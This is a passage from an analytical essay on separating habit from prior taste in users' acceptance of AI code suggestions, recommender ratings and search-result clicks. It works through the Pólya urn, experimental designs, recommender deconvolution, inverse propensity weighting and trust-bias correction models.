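The comparison is between engineers in the same week, so improvements to the tool over time cannot explain the difference. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that earlier users had a familiar tool to fall back on. Either a habit tied to the old tool or a reasonable belief that it was good enough would have that effect. Selection could also explain the difference, because an engineer who had ignored Copilot in her editor and still tried the new agent probably had a particular reason to want it, and people with such a reason tend to stay. In any case, a record of using one assistant seems to be a poor measure of a general liking for AI help, since that liking should have made people more likely to keep the new tool as well.

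### How habit and taste can leave identical logs

Larger or longer logs may not settle why acceptance rises, as the Pólya urn, a standard example from probability theory, shows.

In a simple model of pure habit, every developer has an urn with two balls, one marked "accept" and one marked "reject". When a suggestion appears, she draws a ball at random, does what is marked on it, and returns it with another ball of the same kind. Developers start out identical, and only their own past choices make them differ. The chance that a developer accepts her first suggestion is 1/2. If she does, two of the three balls are now marked "accept", so the chance of accepting the first two suggestions is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of accepting the first three is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

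Now take a second group, whose members have no habits. Each developer has a fixed probability *p* of accepting any suggestion, set purely by prior taste, and the values of *p* are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Across the group, the averages of *p*, *p*² and *p*³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same chances as before.

The match holds for every possible sequence. Consider one with *k* acceptances and *r* rejections, in any order. In the urn, the successive acceptances contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, *k*, the rejections contribute 1, 2, …, *r*, and the denominators run from 2 to *k* + *r* + 1, because the urn gains one ball each time. The probability of the sequence is therefore

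*k*! *r*! / (*k* + *r* + 1)!

In the group with fixed tastes, the probability is the average of *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʳ over all values of *p* from 0 to 1:

∫ *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ʳ d*p* = *k*! *r*! / (*k* + *r* + 1)!

For instance, the sequence accept, reject, accept has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12 in the urn, and 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12 with fixed tastes.

Recording more developers would let a company estimate the frequency of each sequence more precisely, and recording them for longer would add longer sequences, but each sequence has the same frequency in both groups. Heckman's remedy for lasting differences, a separate baseline for each person, doesn't help either, because every order is equally likely in both groups given how many suggestions a developer has accepted in total. An analyst who fitted separate baselines would find that each person had a stable rate and that past choices had no effect, even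 in the group where past choices explain everything. The mix of balls in each urn approaches a fixed proportion as the balls accumulate, so after a year a developer may accept a steady 73% of suggestions and look as though she had always done so.

The example uses a special kind of habit and a special spread of tastes, but for any spread of fixed tastes, there is a habit that imitates it. Identical developers would have such a habit if they accepted each suggestion with exactly the probability that a good forecaster would assign from their past choices. Fixed tastes can't imitate every habit, however. If recent choices strengthened a habit more than old ones, acceptances would come in runs more often than chance allows under fixed tastes. But runs also appear when a developer works through an easy stretch of code and then a hard one, so an analyst has to assume something about the tasks to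 use runs as evidence of habit.

The average acceptance rate is also an unreliable guide. It stays at 50% indefinitely in both groups, so a flat rate doesn't show that users are unaffected by what they have accepted. If everyone who rejected their first suggestion quit, the average for second suggestions would rise to two thirds in either group. A rise among the same people on comparable suggestions does rule out fixed tastes, but it could still come from better prompting or a better model.

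### What withholding suggestions can show

Experiments can separate the two groups of explanations where observation cannot, because the company controls what developers experience. It could withhold some early suggestions from a randomly chosen half of its new users, then later compare how often each half accepts suggestions. If tastes are fixed, the early suggestions had no effect and both halves will accept at the same rate. A difference would show that earlier use affects later acceptance.

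Withholding suggestions from some users can reveal a habit only if it changes the average balance between past acceptances and past rejections. In the Pólya urn, ordinary suggestions add as many "reject" balls as "accept" balls on average. Withholding ten of them changes what happens to particular developers, but the average chance of accepting the eleventh is 50% either way. A trial could instead use ten early suggestions that practically everyone accepts, such as an obvious closing bracket, and withhold those from half of the users. In the urn, developers who saw all ten would have 11 "accept" balls out of 12, and those who saw none would still have one out of two.

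The first section defined habit as a tendency that past acceptances strengthen, and habit in this sense is easier to detect. If only acceptances add a ball to the urn and rejections leave it unchanged, ordinary suggestions also raise later acceptance. The average chance of accepting the eleventh suggestion is shown below.

| First ten suggestions | Fixed tastes | Pólya urn | Urn in which only acceptances add a ball |
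|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones, shown | 50% | 50% | 89% |
| Withheld | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten that everyone accepts, shown | 50% | 92% | 92% |

A difference between the halves would establish state dependence but not which kind, and better prompting could also produce that difference. The choice of early suggestions can narrow the possibilities a little. If they are closing brackets, for example, a change in taste is an unlikely explanation.

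Companies are reluctant to withhold features that users like. de Moor and colleagues report that JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for training new ones, and that this seriously harms the user experience, so they had much less data for one of their models. When they tested another model on about 3,500 users, they left the filter running in both groups. Withholding suggestions from some users for months would harm the user experience more than briefly switching off a filter, and those users could install a rival assistant in the meantime.

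An easier test would use experiments that companies already run. A filter removes suggestions that users would probably reject, so users who have one build up a history with a higher share of acceptances. The published JetBrains results compare users with and without the filter while that difference was in place. If the company then gave both groups the same filter and the same model, any difference in acceptance over the following weeks would have to come from their different histories, provided that similar people had dropped out of each group. Trials of two competing models would work equally well if the company recorded who used which model.

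Colleagues can also complicate a trial that withholds suggestions from some developers. At Microsoft, engineers had 216% higher odds of trying Copilot CLI when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used it. A developer without suggestions may still hear from colleagues how good the suggestions are, or copy the style of a colleague who accepts them. Withholding suggestions from whole teams would reduce this influence, but there are far fewer teams than developers, so the trial would have to be larger.

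### Outages and model changes

Without an experiment, a researcher can look for an accident that resembles one, such as an outage, which withholds suggestions from everyone it affects, whatever their tastes. If users accepted a smaller share of suggestions afterwards than just before, with the same model and similar work, a weakened habit would be one explanation. But an outage usually lasts hours, and a habit built over six months could easily persist, much as shoppers' buying patterns persisted after one missed purchase of water in Levine and Seiler's study of hurricanes. Outages may also coincide with heavy use, and developers can put off tedious work until the assistant returns, which makes the tasks afterwards unusually easy.

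The code that developers write during an outage may be more useful evidence than their behaviour after it. If the Python developer types out a four-line loop whenever the assistant is down but accepts dense one-line lists whenever it is up, saved effort, expectation or habit probably explains her acceptances better than a new preference for dense lines. If she types the dense version herself during an outage, she may have come to prefer it, or she may always have preferred it.

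Microsoft created a longer interruption when it announced, shortly after the end of April 2026, that most engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues used only data from before the announcement, because engineers forced to switch would have looked like willing adopters. But a forced switch could help researchers separate habit from taste. They could observe whether engineers who had accepted nearly everything from the old tool did the same with the new one in their first days, before they had learned how good it was. If they did, that would suggest a general habit of accepting, though they might also reasonably assume that two similar tools are about equally good.

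A change to a worse model can help distinguish expectation from habit, because only an expectation drops as soon as the user notices errors. But someone who barely reads the suggestions doesn't notice the errors, so her expectation stays high and she looks the same in the log as someone with a habit. How quickly she presses Tab, and whether she slows down after a test fails, would be better evidence than acceptance alone.

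Some evidence suggests that developers respond to the quality of suggestions. In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, accepted suggestions tended to come from older versions of the editor. The company that supplied the data would not disclose which model produced each suggestion, but confirmed that newer editors generally used newer models. Its explanation was that the model had learned from older code, so its suggestions fitted less well as the editor and its libraries changed. If so, many developers were still judging the suggestions they saw. But developers who update promptly may be more demanding than those who don't, and a company often changes the interface at the same time as the model. Cursor releases a new version every couple of hours, so there is no clear before and after to compare.

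### Staggered rollouts

Large companies seldom give everyone an assistant on the same day. Suppose one team got it in January and another in May, and both are using the same model in June. Model improvements can't explain a difference between their acceptance rates in June. If nothing about the teams influenced which got it first, a higher rate in the January team would be due to its longer use.

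The date when people start using an assistant usually depends on who they are. 1mg introduced its assistant in phases and recruited enthusiasts within teams to promote it. At Microsoft, particular divisions and individuals received Claude Code before others. Start dates are even harder to interpret when engineers choose them for themselves. Murphy-Hill and colleagues say that they cannot separate the influence of coworkers from the tendency of similar people to work together. Using the date when a team gained access, instead of when each engineer first tried the tool, reduces this problem. It doesn't correct for users who quit, since by June a team that started in January has had four more months to lose its dissatisfied users than a team that started in May.

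Comparing each engineer with herself over time rules out lasting differences between people as an explanation. In the same research, engineers merged 50.1% more pull requests (finished sets of changes to the shared code) in weeks when they used a command-line agent on five or more days than in weeks without one. But an engineer may use the agent most in the weeks when her work suits it, so the researchers treat the figure as an association. A developer's acceptance rate may likewise rise in her sixth month because she has moved from designing a system to writing its tests.

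### Code written before adoption

Code that a developer wrote before she installed an assistant is direct evidence of her earlier preferences. If the Python developer already wrote dense one-line lists, her later acceptance of them needs no special explanation, but if she had always written loops, something has changed. Sergeyuk and colleagues have logs that begin in October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and follow the same developers two years later. Those logs count keystrokes and similar events and don't record style, but a company that also kept the code could compare what each developer used to write with what she now accepts.

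The comparison has to allow for changes that would have happened anyway. Developers change projects, learn new language features and follow new coding rules. Heckman's finding that unmeasured differences between people fade over time also suggests that a baseline from 2022 gets less informative each year. Developers who never adopted an assistant could show how style changes without one, but they are hard to identify. The non-users in the JetBrains logs had never used that company's AI Assistant, but they may well have used another. Among the 62 AI users in the survey, 42 used ChatGPT, 29 used Copilot and 23 used the JetBrains assistant.

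A developer's old code shows what she wrote, which can differ from what she would have chosen. She may have written loops because she could type them without thinking, even though she admired the dense lines in her colleagues' code. When an assistant lets her insert a dense line with one keystroke, she can start writing in the style she already liked, so her habits change without any change in her taste. Offering her both versions at one keystroke each would help a researcher learn which she prefers, if it were done before she had used the assistant for long.

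Newcomers who have never programmed without an assistant have no earlier code for an analyst to consult. Their first tastes formed while they were reading suggestions, so an analyst who uses their first month of logs as a baseline will count anything they had already learned from other assistants as prior preference. At 1mg, the most junior engineers accepted 29% of the generated code, slightly less than the 33% to 34% among their seniors, so less experienced programmers do not always accept more. But that comparison cannot show what the juniors would have preferred without an assistant. A company could test this by delaying access for a randomly chosen half of its trainees, provided they had not already learned with an assistant at university, but it would have to guess how long a person needs to develop their own style.

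## Estimating original tastes from ratings a recommender has shaped

Often nobody recorded what users liked before a recommender reached them, so an analyst has to work backwards from data the recommender has already influenced. On many sites, users rate items, the recommender uses those ratings to suggest more items, and users then rate those too. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) is the most direct attempt to recover users' original tastes from such ratings. Using ratings of things like films, jokes and beers, it tries to label each rating as intrinsic or recommended from a single table of users and items, without dates or a record of what the site recommended.

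Even a full sequence of choices can fit both habit and fixed taste, so a single table of ratings can separate them only with strong assumptions. Gleich (2017) acknowledged in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a talk about the paper, that the task was impossible without a strong model. A user may rate a film because a friend mentioned it or because she saw an advertisement, so even someone who could observe the recommender wouldn't know whether it had caused the rating.

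### How the model adds recommendations to ratings

The model treats the table of observed ratings as the sum of two tables. One contains the "true" ratings, which users would have given without the recommender, and the other contains the ratings the recommender caused. The true ratings still include the influence of friends and advertising, so they are not quite the same as prior preferences.

Recommendations depend on similarities between items. Two films are similar if people who rate one of them above their own average tend to do the same with the other. Suppose two war films have a similarity of 0.8, where 1 would mean that their ratings rise and fall together exactly, and a user has rated the first film one star above her average. From that rating alone, the recommender predicts that she will rate the second film 0.8 stars above her average. If she follows the recommendation and agrees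 with it, 0.8 enters the table, and the next round of recommendations uses the enlarged table. In symbols,

*O* = *T* + *H* ⊙ (*O* *S*)

where *O* is the table of observed ratings, *T* the true ratings and *S* the similarities between items. The product *O* *S* gives the recommender's predictions. *H* contains a 1 for each recommendation that a user followed and agreed with and a 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry, so that only accepted predictions count.

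Nobody knows *H*, and Sinha and colleagues think that only interviews with users could reveal it. They make five assumptions so that they can solve the equation without it:

1. The recommender influences ratings only through similarities between items.
2. In any one round, every user accepts every recommendation with the same probability.
3. Recommendations leave each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, roughly unchanged.
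4. A single number α, between 0 and 1, can represent acceptance in all rounds, so an effect that passes through two rounds has weight α² and one that passes through three has weight α³.
5. These effects shrink fast enough from round to round to have a finite total.

The method's assumptions limit it to recommenders with modest influence. Sinha and colleagues suggest this could mean that users have had the recommender for only a short time, or that its effects are secondary to their own tastes. Neither case fits a developer who has seen an assistant's suggestions all day for six months.

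The label "recommended" describes how a rating got into the table, not whether it reflects the user's taste. If a user follows a recommendation to a film she would have loved anyway, the model still attributes her rating to the recommender.

### Reducing the strongest shared patterns

Under these assumptions, the true ratings determine the similarities, and the successive rounds of recommendations add up to a geometric series:

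*O* = *T* (*I* + α*S* + α²*S*² + …) = *T* (*I* − α*S*)⁻¹

where *I* is the table that leaves *T* unchanged when the two are multiplied. Solving for *T* requires a standard technique called singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of shared rating patterns. In one such pattern, some users might rate war films above their average and romantic comedies below it, while others do the reverse. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, which is large when the pattern accounts for much of the variation in the ratings. In this model, the recommender strengthens the patterns that already exist and does not create new ones. A pattern with true strength τ appears in the observed table with strength

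σ = τ / (1 − ατ²)

Solving this for τ gives the formula that the method applies to every pattern:

τ = −1/(2ασ) + √(1/(4α²σ²) + 1/α)

With α = 1, an observed strength of 2 becomes −0.25 + √1.0625, or about 0.78, and an observed strength of 0.5 becomes −1 + √2, or about 0.41. The stronger pattern loses 61% of its strength and the weaker one only 17%, so the stronger pattern goes from four times as strong as the weaker one to less than twice as strong. The method then adds the weakened patterns back together to estimate the true ratings.

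The result depends heavily on α. With α = 0.1, an observed strength of 2 becomes 1.53 instead of 0.78, and as α approaches zero, the method attributes almost everything to users' own tastes. α cannot be determined from the table of ratings, because every value gives a set of true ratings that would have produced exactly the observed table. Sinha and colleagues used α = 1 for all their real data because it separates recommended ratings from the others most clearly. That is reasonable for a detector, but it means they assumed the strength of the feedback rather than measuring it.

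To label individual ratings, the researchers compare each observed rating with its estimated true value. If every pattern shrank by the same proportion, plotting one against the other would give a straight line. Since strong patterns shrink more, some ratings fall away from the line. The researchers fit a line for each item, using a technique that ignores outliers, and score each rating by its distance from that line. A dataset's score is the fraction of its ratings that score above zero, so 0.05 means the method flagged 5% of them.

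### Tests with and without a known answer

Only a simulation could show whether the method labels individual ratings correctly. Sinha and colleagues created 1,000 artificial users and 100 items, then ran ten rounds in which users accepted some of their top ten recommendations. The method identified the ratings that came from recommendations well, though less well when users had given few ratings to begin with, and the overall score rose with the true amount of influence. But the simulated recommender used similarities between items, as the method assumes, so a different kind of recommender would have been a harder test.

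The scores for real data were as follows.

| Ratings | Share flagged | Feedback in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Jester jokes, two sets | 0.049 and 0.039 | Reportedly none |
| MusicLab songs, weaker influence | 0.107 | Download counts, songs in random order |
| MusicLab songs, stronger influence | 0.151 | Download counts, songs sorted by popularity |
| Fine Foods | 0.121 | No explicit recommender |
| RateBeer | 0.153 | No explicit recommender |
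| Wine Ratings | 0.160 | No explicit recommender |
| BeerAdvocate | 0.222 | No explicit recommender |
| Netflix | 0.266 | Recommender, effect unknown |
| MovieLens films, three sets | 0.283, 0.303 and 0.382 | Recommender, effect unknown |

Jester and MusicLab are the only real datasets for which the researchers claimed to know what feedback had occurred. Jester's low scores are what we should see if, as they say, the site ran no recommender. But the paper they cite for the Jester data, by Goldberg and colleagues, presents a recommendation algorithm, which is some reason for caution about that claim.

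Salganik, Dodds and Watts describe MusicLab, an experiment on social influence, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs, rate them and download them. Some, chosen at random, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate worlds, where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more popular in all eight worlds than they were among people choosing independently, and the most successful songs differed from one world to another. The effect was greater in a second experiment that sorted the songs by popularity.

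The method correctly gave the second experiment a higher score than the first. However, Sinha and colleagues describe the lower-influence dataset as having no download counts, which appears to be a mistake. Its 7,149 users are everyone in the first experiment, and 5,708 of them saw the counts, according to *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets* (Salganik, 2008). The comparison is therefore between two levels of influence, and the experiments also differed in how they laid out the songs. A better test would have compared people within one experiment, since they were randomly assigned to see the counts or not. In the second experiment, 1,446 people chose without the counts and 5,746 chose with them. The people without counts form a holdout whose choices show what this population liked before any influence, but not what a particular person in one of the eight worlds would have chosen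 without the counts.

There is no ground truth to check the MovieLens and Netflix results against. The MovieLens score rises across three increasingly large datasets, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to recommendations accumulating over time. They also suggest that Netflix scored lower than MovieLens because Netflix's recommender matched users' true tastes better. But a recommender that most users ignored would also score low. In his talk, Gleich listed as future work a check against logs of the recommendations users had received.

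### When a shared taste looks like feedback

The formula weakens strong patterns regardless of what made them strong. If thousands of people like war films for their own reasons, the pattern in their ratings will be as strong as one that a recommender has amplified, and the formula will weaken both equally.

The method seems to have mistaken something else for a recommender's influence in the alcohol ratings. BeerAdvocate had no explicit recommender, Gleich said, yet the method flagged 22% of its ratings, more than in either MusicLab experiment and not far below Netflix. Sinha and colleagues were surprised that all three alcohol datasets scored higher than Fine Foods, and guessed that the cause was features that correlate with ratings, such as a beer's strength or a wine's age. If they are right, the method counted an ordinary preference for strong beer as a recommender's influence. Gleich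 suggested another possible cause, other forms of feedback on these sites, such as users seeing each other's opinions, which the model would also count as the recommender's. The ratings alone can't show which explanation is correct.

Sinha and colleagues' evidence from individual Netflix titles has the same weakness. Indian films tended to have high scores, and the researchers thought immigrants might have used the recommender to find films from their native country. But people who grew up with the same films would probably rate them alike without any recommender. Television series had low scores, which the researchers had expected because a series takes longer to watch and has its own following. Of 40 series with at least two seasons, 31 had a higher score for the first season than for the second. This fits the idea that people need a recommendation to start a series but not to continue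 it. However, first seasons also attract viewers with more varied tastes, including those who give up.

Several of the published reviews of *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (NIPS 2016) raise related doubts. One reviewer suspected that the scores partly reflected how many ratings each item had. The MovieLens figures are consistent with this, since the average number of ratings per film rises from about 138 to 388 to 1,364 as the score rises. But Netflix had nearly 6,000 ratings per title and a lower score than any of the MovieLens sets, so the number of ratings can't be the whole explanation. Another reviewer objected that popular recommendation algorithms do not fit the paper's equation and that users do not all accept recommendations at the same rate.

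The model lets recommendations change ratings but keeps users' true ratings fixed through every round, which is a deeper problem for separating taste from habit. Suppose a user spends a year watching recommended film noir, comes to love it, and then finds and rates other noir films by herself. The model has no place for these later ratings. She didn't give them by accepting a recommendation, but she wouldn't have given them without the recommender. They express an induced preference, which the method has to treat as either original taste or feedback.

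### Using the record of what the site recommended

A company that runs a recommender has a record of which items it recommended, as one of the NIPS reviewers pointed out. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) uses this record to address a problem in how sites collect ratings. If a site happens to recommend dramas to two users who both like dramas, it gets high ratings from both and recommends more dramas. It may never collect the ratings that would show that one of them also likes horror films and the other science fiction.

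Their remedy builds on inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to ratings that the site was unlikely to collect. Suppose 100 fans of science fiction would give a new film five stars and 100 other users would give it two, for an average of 3.5. The site recommends the film to each fan with a probability of 80% and to each of the others with a probability of 20%. If everyone who gets the recommendation rates the film, the site collects about 80 fives and 20 twos, which average 4.4. The analyst then divides each rating's weight by its propensity, the probability that the site would recommend the film to that user. Each five counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 ratings and each two as 1/0.2 = 5 ratings. The 80 fives then stand for 100 users and the 20 twos for another 100, so the weighted average is again 3.5.

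The calculation fails if the site never recommends the film to one of the groups, because no weight can make up for ratings that don't exist. Every recommendation must have some chance of occurring, a condition called positivity. Very small chances also cause trouble, because a user who had only a 1% chance of getting the recommendation would count as 100 people.

Many recommenders violate positivity because they never recommend the same item to a user twice. Krauth and colleagues therefore developed a version called causal adjustment for feedback loops, or CAFL. The site's past data influence its next recommendations only through its current estimates of what users like, so CAFL uses the probability of each recommendation given those estimates. If the site could not have recommended an item at a given time, CAFL substitutes the user's rating from a time when it could. This is valid only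 if the user would respond to the recommendation the same way at both times.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, CAFL reduced the average squared error of predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, about 9%. An earlier correction by Pan and colleagues reduced it to 1.896. Krauth and colleagues tested CAFL only on simulated users. In their other simulations, a model trained on ratings of randomly chosen items usually predicted better than one corrected by CAFL. CAFL is a substitute for such random data, which few companies would want to collect at scale because most random recommendations are bad.

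CAFL corrects for who rated what, but not for how recommendations may have changed the ratings themselves. Suppose half of the science fiction fans in the example acquired their taste from a year of recommendations. Before that year, those 50 people would have given the film two stars, and the average would have been 2.75. The weighted average would still be 3.5, because the site would collect the same ratings with the same probabilities as in the original example. Krauth and colleagues say that their method can accommodate tastes that vary over time if it is used with a model that allows for this. Such a model could follow a change in taste, but it could not be used to determine whether the recommender caused the change, because their causal account does not include any effect of recommendations on tastes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025)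 does include that effect, in a theoretical model where users' tastes gradually shift towards what is recommended.

### What code and text suggestions would require

Both methods need many users to respond to the same items. Thousands of people rate the same film, but a code assistant writes most suggestions for one particular file, so hardly anyone else sees them. An analyst would first need to sort suggestions into types, such as dense one-line lists and four-line loops, and record how often each developer accepts each type. Suggested email phrases would need similar groups, perhaps by tone or length. The results would depend on how the analyst chose the groups, since a developer who likes dense lists may dislike other kinds of dense code.

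Deconvolution would also need a new description of how feedback spreads. A recommender suggests items to a user because she accepted similar ones, but training a code assistant changes a single model that serves everyone, and colleagues then read and copy the code it writes. Even then, the method would still treat shared tastes as feedback. This would matter more for code than for films because programmers share many conventions learned long before they used an assistant, such as indenting Python by four spaces. These conventions would form some of the strongest patterns in the table, and the formula would reduce them most.

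Inverse propensity weighting is easier to adapt because the company controls the assistant and can calculate and log how likely its model was to produce a given type of suggestion. But a filter with a fixed cut-off, such as Copilot's in 2022, leaves no responses to weight for suggestions below the cut-off. The company would have to let a few of these suggestions through at random and record the probability of showing each one.

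Weighting would then estimate how often developers would accept dense lines if the assistant showed them to everyone, but it would not reveal why developers accepted them.

To find out whether earlier suggestions changed a developer's response, the analysis would have to account for her history as well as the latest suggestion. Weighting each developer by how unlikely her exact history was soon becomes impractical. Even if each of 200 past suggestions had a 90% chance of appearing, the whole sequence would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance, and a single developer would count as more than a billion. The company could avoid this by randomly assigning each developer one of two kinds of early experience, as in the trials in the previous section, because each kind would then have a probability of one half.

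## Measuring trust in search rankings by swapping results

A researcher can reorder a page of search results without changing the results. If a user chooses the result that suits her best, she will still click on it after it moves. If she keeps clicking on the top result whatever it is, she is responding to its position. The top result is normally the one the search engine scores highest, so she may have learned that it is usually good and rely on that instead of comparing results.

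### Normal, swapped and reversed results

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, recorded the eye movements of Cornell University students as they used Google to answer ten questions. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five asked for a fact. In the first phase, the 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. This alone proves little, since Google may have put the better result first.

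The second phase, with usable recordings of 16 students, tested that possibility. A program intercepted each page of results on its way from Google. Six students saw the normal order, five saw the top two results swapped, and five saw the whole list reversed. None of them suspected anything. Judges who had not taken part then ranked the results by how relevant their summaries looked. The table shows how often students chose the first result on pages where they clicked only one of the top two.

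| Order shown | Better result first | Better result second | Equally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 19 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 9 of 10 |
| Top two swapped | 15 of 16 | 10 of 17 | 11 of 14 |

Students nearly always chose the better result when it came first, but they chose it only 9 times out of 24 when it came second. Where the judges saw no difference, students took the first result 20 times out of 24. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, calculated that if relevance alone decided the clicks, a contrast this large between the first two cases would have a probability of 0.003 in either group. But the calculation treats each page as independent evidence, and all the pages came from only about a dozen students. The 2005 paper concluded that users have substantial trust in the search engine. The 2007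 article concluded only that position matters and offered trust as a conjecture.

*In Google we trust*, by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues and also published in 2007, reported the same bias towards higher links, even when those links had less relevant summaries. This is probably not independent confirmation. The two teams overlap heavily, and The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell U Study Reveals Students Trust in Google* (2007) describes 22 undergraduates answering ten questions. Joachims and colleagues also recruited 22 participants for their second phase.

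### Trust, reading order and saved effort

People can keep clicking the top result after a swap for reasons other than trust. Position bias means that people often don't choose lower results because they don't look at them. Trust bias is the extra chance that they choose a result because the engine ranked it high, whatever its quality. The Cornell researchers focused on the top two results because students looked at both about equally often. But students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second beforehand only 57% of the time, so in many cases they hadn't compared the two, and trust couldn't have influenced a comparison. A student who stops at the first result that seems good enough may only be saving effort. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) treats saved effort as the widely accepted explanation and trust in the engine's expertise as a possible additional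 one.

Keane, O'Brien and Smyth (2008), in *Are People Biased in Their Use of Search Engines?*, leaned towards the explanation that people click top results to save effort. They asked 30 science students in Dublin to answer 16 questions using an imitation of Google that showed results in normal or reversed order. Google's top result received 70% of first clicks in its usual place and 10% at the bottom. The tenth result received 2% at the bottom and 41% at the top. Keane and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by two of them in which people favoured top results even in plain text lists. Trust in a particular search engine can't explain that, although people may have learned that lists in general begin with the best items.

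Other evidence supports the trust explanation. *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007) found that people looking for a fact tried the top results even when they thought them less relevant, which is hard to explain by their stopping at the first good result. Glick et al. concluded from an economic analysis of click rates that rank affects clicks partly by directing users' attention but mainly by lending websites the search engine's reputation. Both effects are probably real, and their relative size seems to depend on the task.

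None of these experiments observed anyone learning to trust Google. Of the 34 students recruited for the first Cornell phase, 31 already used it as their main search engine, and there was no comparison group of newcomers. It is still reasonable to infer that the students had learned to expect good results at the top. In the Dublin experiment, 14 other students ranked the results without knowing Google's order, and their average ranking agreed closely with it, so using Google would have taught people to expect this.

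The students also changed their behavior when the order got worse. In the Cornell experiment, the average rank of a clicked result was 2.66 with the normal list and 4.03 with the reversed one, and students looked further down the page. An expectation that adjusts to evidence would produce this shift, unlike a rigid habit of clicking at the top. But the results they clicked in the reversed list were still less relevant on average, and Pan and colleagues found that the students were less successful despite their greater scrutiny.

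Trust may also weaken over time. In 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment with 25 German students (*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Google's top result received about 80% of first clicks when shown first, 55% when shown second and 50% when shown last, far more than the 10% in Dublin. Relevance affected clicks more than position did. However, most of the students were taking subjects related to library and information studies, and may have learned to search carefully. They also judged relevance themselves after each task, so their clicks may have influenced their ratings.

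### A formula for trust bias

Agarwal and colleagues (2019) proposed a click model that includes both biases, and Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020) rewrote it in a simpler form in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*. Let θₖ be the chance that a user looks at the result at rank *k*, and *r* the chance that the result is relevant to her. With position bias alone, she clicks if she looks and the result is relevant, so the chance of a click is θₖ*r*.

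To add trust bias, suppose that a user who looks at a relevant result clicks on it with probability ε⁺ₖ, and a user who looks at an irrelevant one clicks with probability ε⁻ₖ. Both probabilities can be higher near the top of the page. Then

P(click at rank *k*) = θₖ [ε⁺ₖ*r* + ε⁻ₖ(1 − *r*)]

Collecting the terms that contain *r* gives

P(click at rank *k*) = αₖ*r* + βₖ

where αₖ = θₖ(ε⁺ₖ − ε⁻ₖ) and βₖ = θₖε⁻ₖ. A formula that multiplies by one number and adds another is called affine. Here β is the click rate that a worthless result would get at that rank, and α is how much more a perfect result would get.

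Suppose everyone looks at the top result, and users click on 80% of relevant results there and 30% of irrelevant ones. Then α = 0.5 and β = 0.3. A result with relevance 0.2 gets a click rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.40, and one with relevance 0.6 gets 0.60. The second result is three times as relevant but gets only 1.5 times as many clicks.

Position bias cannot compress the ratio this way, because it multiplies both click rates by the same number. A researcher can therefore look for trust bias by comparing the same two results at different ranks. In the Dublin experiment, Google's best result got 1.7 times as many first clicks as its tenth when each was at the top, and five times as many when each was at the bottom. Trust bias would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove trust bias, because the tenth result in the normal list comes after nine better ones, and most people have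 clicked on something before they reach it.

### Correcting the click rates

If α and β are known, an analyst can reverse the formula by subtracting β from the click rate and dividing by α:

estimated relevance = (click rate − β) / α

For the two results in the example, this gives (0.40 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.2 and (0.60 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.6. The formula also works on single responses. Each click counts as (1 − 0.3)/0.5 = 1.4, and each response without a click counts as −0.6. Over many users, these values average out to the right relevance.

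Inverse propensity weighting, described in the previous section, only divides click rates by the chance that users look at a result, so it cannot subtract the clicks that trust adds. Suppose result A has a relevance of 0.2 and appears first, where all users look at it and 40% click. Result B has a relevance of 0.4 and appears fifth, where half of users look at it. Those who look click on 80% of relevant results and never on irrelevant ones, so 16% of users click B. Dividing by the chance of looking gives 0.40 for A and 0.32 for B, so A still ranks above B although B is twice as relevant. The affine correction gives 0.2 and 0.4. Vardasbi and colleagues proved that no set of weights removes trust bias in general unless the analyst already knows how relevant the results are.

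The correction needs α and β for every rank, and showing results in random order helps measure them. When every result is equally likely to appear at each rank, any difference in average click rates between ranks must come from the ranks themselves. If there is only position bias, comparing these averages shows how much less often people look at lower results. With trust bias, each rank has two unknowns, so the researcher also needs results whose relevance somebody has judged independently. If results judged to be 0.2 and 0.6 relevant get click rates of 0.40 and 0.60 at the top rank, then α = (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.6 − 0.2) = 0.5 and β = 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3.

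Without those judgments, the two click rates would equally fit relevances of 0.4 and 0.6 with no trust bias. Random order helps because it also shows the pair in fifth place, where they would get 8% and 24%. Without trust bias, those relevances could not produce this threefold difference, because the click rates would differ by a factor of only 1.5. Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2021), in *Unifying Online and Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, observed that researchers had used random orders to measure position bias, but that the only known method for estimating trust bias was statistical. That method alternates between estimating the results' relevance and estimating the bias parameters, so an error in one can carry over to the other.

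Wrong parameters leave bias that more data cannot remove, as Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, showed. If the analyst uses estimates α̂ and β̂, the average error in the estimated relevance is

[(α − α̂)*r* + (β − β̂)] / α̂

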